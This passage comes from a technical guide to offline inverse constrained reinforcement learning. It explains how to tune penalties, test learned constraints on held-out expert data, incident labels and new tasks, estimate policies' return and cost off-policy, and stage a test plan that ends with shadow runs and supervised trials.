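The inference run and the final policy need separate penalties, because inference has to reach violations in the log and the final policy has to avoid them. Setting the penalties in the following order keeps their effects separate.

1. Set the inference penalty first. Lower β until the solution's mean return exceeds the expert's by more than the estimation error, then stop, since lower values depend on fewer trajectories. The four-route arithmetic is the basis for this rule. Experiments confirm only that too strong a penalty reduces return.
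2. If the training method uses semi-gradient updates, convert the policy corrections into density ratios before computing any return or cost. Both theory and experiments support this step.
3. Keep β fixed and vary the sparsity charge or cut-off, then keep the charge fixed and vary β. A prohibition that disappears when β changes slightly may reflect the penalty and not the expert. This advice also comes from the example, where a change in β alone moved the prohibition from A to C.
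4. Freeze the constraint and choose a new β for the final policy. Train that policy once with the constraint and once without it, and list the regions that both versions avoid. The constraint is untested there. The reasoning comes from route D.
5. For a soft constraint, add an overestimate of total cost and try several radii. Experiments support this for costs that a designer supplied, but not for inferred ones.
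6. Choose the caution of the constraint according to where it will be used next.

| Intended use | Constraint | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| The logged task, with no exploration | minimal | close to the log, after filtering out flagged steps |
| A new reward on familiar routes | minimal, once someone has checked the routes that have become attractive | close to the log, with a weaker penalty if the routes are well covered |
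| An agent that explores | pessimistic, relaxed one region at a time as evidence arrives | free within the constraint |

These choices follow from the example. Yue and colleagues found that constraints transfer better than reward corrections. This supports keeping an explicit constraint in the last two cases, but it doesn't determine how much that constraint should forbid.

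## Testing a learned constraint without the environment

A learned constraint can forbid things that experts do safely, permit dangerous behavior, or become wrong when the task changes. A policy trained with a correct constraint can still be unsafe. Detecting each of these failures requires different evidence, and an ordinary log contains only some of it.

| Question | Evidence needed | Available in an ordinary log? |
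|---|---|---|
| Does the constraint forbid what experts do? | expert trajectories kept out of training | yes |
| Does it miss violations? | incident records, expert review or other labels | no |
| Does it hold on a new task? | expert data and labels from that task | partly, if the log covers several tasks |
| Is the resulting policy safe? | trial runs of the policy | only roughly, and only for behaviour the log covers |

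### False alarms on held-out expert data

The analyst sets aside some expert trajectories before training and counts how many the learned constraint flags. If it flags none of n independent trajectories, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 trajectories. If it flags three of the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

The limit should be based on the number of trajectories, because time steps within a trajectory are not independent. A car in a permitted lane will almost certainly still be in it a tenth of a second later, so the second record adds almost no information. If each of the 300 trajectories has 1,000 steps, treating all 300,000 steps as independent gives a limit of 0.001%, which is too low. The 50,000 or so expert transitions that Zhang and colleagues used for each robot task come from only 50 trajectories. If someone held out all 50 and the constraint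 flagged none, the limit would be about 6%, rather than the 0.006% obtained by counting transitions.

Trajectories can be correlated too. Suppose five drivers made 60 trips each. The usual correction divides the number of trips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trips per driver and ρ is the correlation between trips by the same driver. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 trips are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 7%. If each driver behaves identically on every trip, there are only five independent observations. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few, and the exact limit is 45%.

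The split should therefore keep each driver's or physician's records together. If conditions drift, the test data should also come from after the training period. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, built test sets from a water treatment plant's sensor logs, starting a week, a month and three months after the training period.

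A constraint that forbids nothing passes this test. So does the pessimistic constraint in the four-route example, because the held-out expert trips all follow route B. All 64 sets of forbidden cells that leave B open would pass, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The test also assumes that the expert obeyed the constraint, but a flag on one of the rare high vasopressor doses in the sepsis records could be a false alarm or a correct detection.

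### Finding missed violations

To measure how often a constraint misses violations, someone has to label the violations in the log. Incident reports are the easiest source of these labels. If the constraint flags all of 30 independent incidents, its miss rate for incidents of that kind is below about 10%. But reports tend to cover violations that caused visible harm, so near misses need a separate check.

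Expert review covers more, but it takes many reviews when violations are rare. Suppose a log contains one treatment decision for each of 10,000 patients. The constraint flags 100 of them, and reviewers confirm that 80 were dangerous. They also review 200 random decisions from the other 9,900 and find nothing wrong. Up to 1.5% of the unflagged decisions, or about 147, could still be dangerous. The constraint might then have caught only 80 of 227 dangerous decisions, or 35%. Reviewers can use their time better by taking a larger sample just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and a smaller one elsewhere. They should judge each decision before seeing whether the constraint flagged it.

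A written rule can also supply labels. The analyst picks a limit that the experts are known to follow, such as a maximum infusion rate, and withholds it from the method in any form. If the method cannot recover this limit, the analyst has little reason to trust the unknown limits it infers. Recovering it is weaker evidence that the method works, because written rules are usually simple thresholds, while an unwritten rule may depend on the patient's history.

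### Testing on a new task

Researchers test whether a learned constraint transfers by running new policies. *ILCL* (2025) infers logical rules about behaviour over time. Its experiments used 10, 4 and 4 new environments for the three tasks, with a new policy trained in each environment. An episode counted as a violation if the policy broke the true constraint at any step. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization* (2023) reports tests in 6,000 simulated environments, where robots carried trays, wiped surfaces or followed walls, and then on a real robot carrying a tray.

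An analyst who has only a log can hold out a whole task, site or year. If the held-out task gives route C a return of 12, its expert takes C, and the pessimistic constraint learned from the original task flags every trip. This exposes a fault that the ordinary held-out test could not have found. A constraint that is too permissive still passes, because this expert also avoids forbidden cells.

### What the research metrics measure

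Published work mostly reports overlap, violating steps per episode, and return. Overlap compares the predicted and true unsafe regions directly, dividing their shared area by their combined area. The other two metrics describe a policy trained under the learned constraint, so they depend on the policy as well as the constraint.

Suppose a maze has 1,000 cells, of which 100 are unsafe:

| Constraint | Unsafe cells flagged | Unsafe cells missed | Safe cells flagged | Safe cells permitted | Overlap |
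|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 0.50 |
| Narrow | 80 | 20 | 0 | 900 | 0.80 |

The narrow constraint has the better overlap, but it can be more dangerous than the broad one. If the fastest route to the goal crosses ten of the cells it misses, a policy trained under it will commit ten violations on every trip. That policy will probably also get a higher return than one trained under the broad constraint, which has to take a detour, so comparing overlap and return would favor the more dangerous constraint. If a constraint flagged all 1,000 cells, its overlap would be 0.10, and the policy trained under it would commit no violations but would be useless.

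An example is the constraint that Zhang and colleagues trained only on simulated violations, which rejected every suboptimal transition. On the BlockedAnt task, it ranked forbidden states above permitted ones 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the full method. Yet its policy committed 163 violations per episode against the full method's 15, probably because the strict cut-off left too little data to train on. On HalfCheetah, the same fault led to zero violations, probably because the robot hardly moved.

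Averages also don't show how violations are spread across episodes. An average of 3 violating steps per episode could mean 3 in every episode or 300 in one episode out of a hundred. Under a hard constraint, every episode fails in the first case and only 1% fail in the second. The share of episodes with a violation, which Liu and colleagues use in their benchmark, distinguishes the two cases but doesn't measure how long each violation lasts, so it is useful to report both the share and the average.

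A bad controller can also make a good constraint look worse than it is. In the Zigzag maze, a planner with the true map still spent 6% of its time in the unsafe region because the controller cut across corners.

#### The fixed 15% cut-off

The overlap scores in those mazes also depend on the rule that the highest-scoring 15% of positions count as unsafe. If only 5% of a maze is truly unsafe, even a perfect ranking gets an overlap of only 5/15, or 0.33, because the cut-off also flags another 10% that is safe.

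A much worse ranking could get the same score. Suppose a method ranks a safe 10% of the maze above every unsafe position. Its top 15% still contains the whole unsafe region, so its overlap is also 0.33. With a cut-off of 5%, the perfect ranking would score 1 and the other would score 0. If 30% of the maze were unsafe, even a perfect ranking would miss half of the unsafe region at the 15% cut-off. Someone with a real log doesn't know the true share, so they can't use a score obtained this way to choose their own cut-off.

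### What benchmarks supply and users lack

Liu and colleagues explain that their benchmark does not use real demonstrations because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so the inferred constraints could not be checked. Instead, they wrote constraints into simulators and trained artificial experts to obey them. This makes comparison possible, but the final score depends on the true constraint and a simulator in which to run the policy, neither of which is available in a hospital or on a road.

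Access to the environment also gives a less visible advantage in choosing settings. Quan and colleagues' example command for running ICSDICE on the ant task sets several values, including an alpha of 0.0001, a beta of 0.5, a cost penalty weight of 0.0005 and a cost limit of 0.9. A user with a new log cannot know whether those values carry over. Zhang and colleagues list environment-dependent loss weights as a limitation of their method. They also perturbed the expert's actions with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the mazes and 2 on the robots, and no one knows what value would be right for drug doses.

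The problem affects offline reinforcement learning in general. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing methods rely on undocumented online interactions to tune their settings. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a fairer comparison that fixes the range of settings in advance and counts every trial episode used to choose among them. Offline ICRL would benefit from the same rule, and from counting every time researchers consult the true constraint.

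### Estimating a policy's return and cost

Without trial runs, an analyst can still estimate a policy's performance from the log by off-policy evaluation, as Fang and colleagues did for sepsis treatment. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, describe two basic ways to do it. One learns the value Q(s, a) of following the policy after each action and averages it over the policy's starting situations. The other reweights the logged rewards:

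return = Σ d(s, a) w(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

As before, d is the log's occupancy measure and w is the density ratio. Replacing r with c gives the expected total cost. Weights from a semi-gradient method first need the conversion described in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, or the cost estimate will be wrong.

A policy that exploits a gap in the learned constraint will have an estimated cost of zero if the estimate uses the learned cost function c. Testing the policy against the true constraint requires costs from another source, such as the reviewers' labels.

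#### Why the estimate weakens away from the log

In the four-route example, suppose a policy takes A on half its trips and B on the other half, and the log has 200 trips, including four along A. Each trip along A gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each trip along B gets 0.86, so the four trips along A carry half the total weight. By a standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 200 trips give about as much information as 15 trips made under the policy itself. If reviewers have labelled the trips along A as violations, the estimated violation rate is 50%, which matches the policy's true rate. But the estimate would have been 25% if the log had happened to contain two such trips, and 75% if it had contained six.

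The reweighting formula also requires the log to contain everything the policy does. For example, a policy that follows B on 80% of trips and the unlogged route D on 20% has a true return of 8.2 and violates the constraint on a fifth of its trips. The logged trips along B get a weight of 1.38 and all others get zero, so the estimated return is 6.4 and the estimated violation rate is zero. The average weight is 0.8 instead of 1 because a fifth of the policy's behaviour is missing from the log. Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this problem and changes the estimated return to 8, so the analyst should check the average before any rescaling.

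The value-based approach does produce a number for D, but only by extrapolation, and no record can correct it.

#### Choosing between estimates

Different settings produce different value estimates, and the obvious test on held-out records can score a wrong estimate better than the true one. The test compares each value with the reward that follows plus the value of the next state, and squares the difference. Suppose a dose leads with equal probability to state G, where the patient goes on to earn 12, or to state H, where the patient earns 8. With no earlier reward and no discounting, the true values are 10 for the dose, 12 for G and 8 for H. Their squared error is 4 at the first step, because 10 differs from both 12 and 8 by 2, and 0 at the second. If the estimate is instead 11 for G and 9 for H, with the dose still at 10, the squared error is 1 at each step, for a lower total of 2.

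Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this by comparing the candidates in a tournament. They multiply each unsquared error by the difference between two candidates' values for the same state and action, then average the products over the held-out records. In the example, the true values score 0. The wrong values score 0 at the first step, where the candidates agree, and 1 at the second, so the true values win. The full method also subtracts a penalty, which is the same for both candidates here, and scores each candidate by its worst comparison. It performed about as well as an earlier tournament method in two sets of experiments, and often better on the hopper robot. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate in the set, so the method still picks a winner when every candidate is wrong about D.

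### Choosing settings offline

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several ways to choose a policy's settings from a log. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, describes the simplest, which is to train policies under many settings and rank them by the average value each policy's own critic assigns. The ranking takes little compute, but critics tend to overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the log, so it may favor the policy whose critic has the largest errors.

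Fellows and colleagues predict returns with a set of dynamics models instead. They tune the models until the prediction error is small and roughly matches the disagreement between the models. An error much larger than the disagreement means the models are overconfident. They then run each policy in the models and use the median return as the prediction. Across 28 tuning tasks, this prediction had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true return on 18. On ten tasks where they also tried standard off-policy evaluation, their method met the same criterion on six and the best alternative on four. The models usually disagree more when data are scarce, which is a useful warning, but disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, as in the warehouse example.

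Coblin and colleagues had no simulator of their water treatment plant, so they compared models on real sensor data. Neural networks trained to predict the next second tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. Models that stitched together similar logged moments stayed realistic for longer and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. They left out a different block of time for each of five models and judged each setting by its worst rank among the five. The same precaution is sensible when testing a learned constraint, although their system only predicted sensor readings and never controlled the plant.

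All these methods rank policies by reward or by prediction error, so they should not be used to choose the constraint. A constraint that wrongly permits route A leads to a higher predicted return, so choosing by return favours constraints that forbid too little. The constraint's settings should instead be chosen by how often it raises false alarms and how well it detects labelled violations. Predicted return should be used only after that, to choose among policies whose estimated cost is acceptable.

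Held-out data also becomes less reliable as a test each time an analyst uses it to choose a constraint. A constraint with a true false-alarm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 trajectories. If the analyst tries 20 such constraints and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will flag none. The analyst therefore needs one set of trajectories for choosing a constraint and another, used only once, for the final figure.

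### A test plan

The order below puts the cheap tests first, so that a constraint with an obvious fault never reaches the stages that involve risk.

| Stage | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the log | set aside whole trajectories by person and date, before any tuning | the same person or episode appears on both sides |
| 2. Expert check | count the held-out expert trajectories that the constraint flags | the upper limit exceeds what users will tolerate, or the flags cluster in one group |
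| 3. Violation check | test on incidents, blind reviews and a withheld written rule | a known incident passes, or the method does not recover the withheld rule |
| 4. Transfer check | test on experts from an unused task, site or period | many more flags than at stage 2 |
| 5. Policy estimate | estimate return and labelled cost from the log | average weight well below 1, a few trajectories dominate, or the estimates disagree |
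| 6. Shadow run | let the policy propose actions while people stay in control | experts reject proposals that the constraint permits, or often take actions that it forbids |
| 7. Supervised trial | let the policy act in low-risk cases, with someone ready to stop it | any violation of a hard constraint, frequent interventions, or cost above the estimate |

In the shadow run, the experts react to situations that the old log may not contain, which provides new labels at little risk. The shadow run cannot replace the trial, because it does not show where the policy's own actions would lead. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment.

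Tests on the log won't catch every bad policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) finds correlations of only 0.30 to 0.36 between statistics about the selected training data and the policies' costs over 2,000 episodes. The paper also uses the 100 evaluation episodes from each run to put an upper limit on the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget. With no violations in 100 independent episodes, that limit is 3%. Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and a retrained policy needs a new set of episodes.
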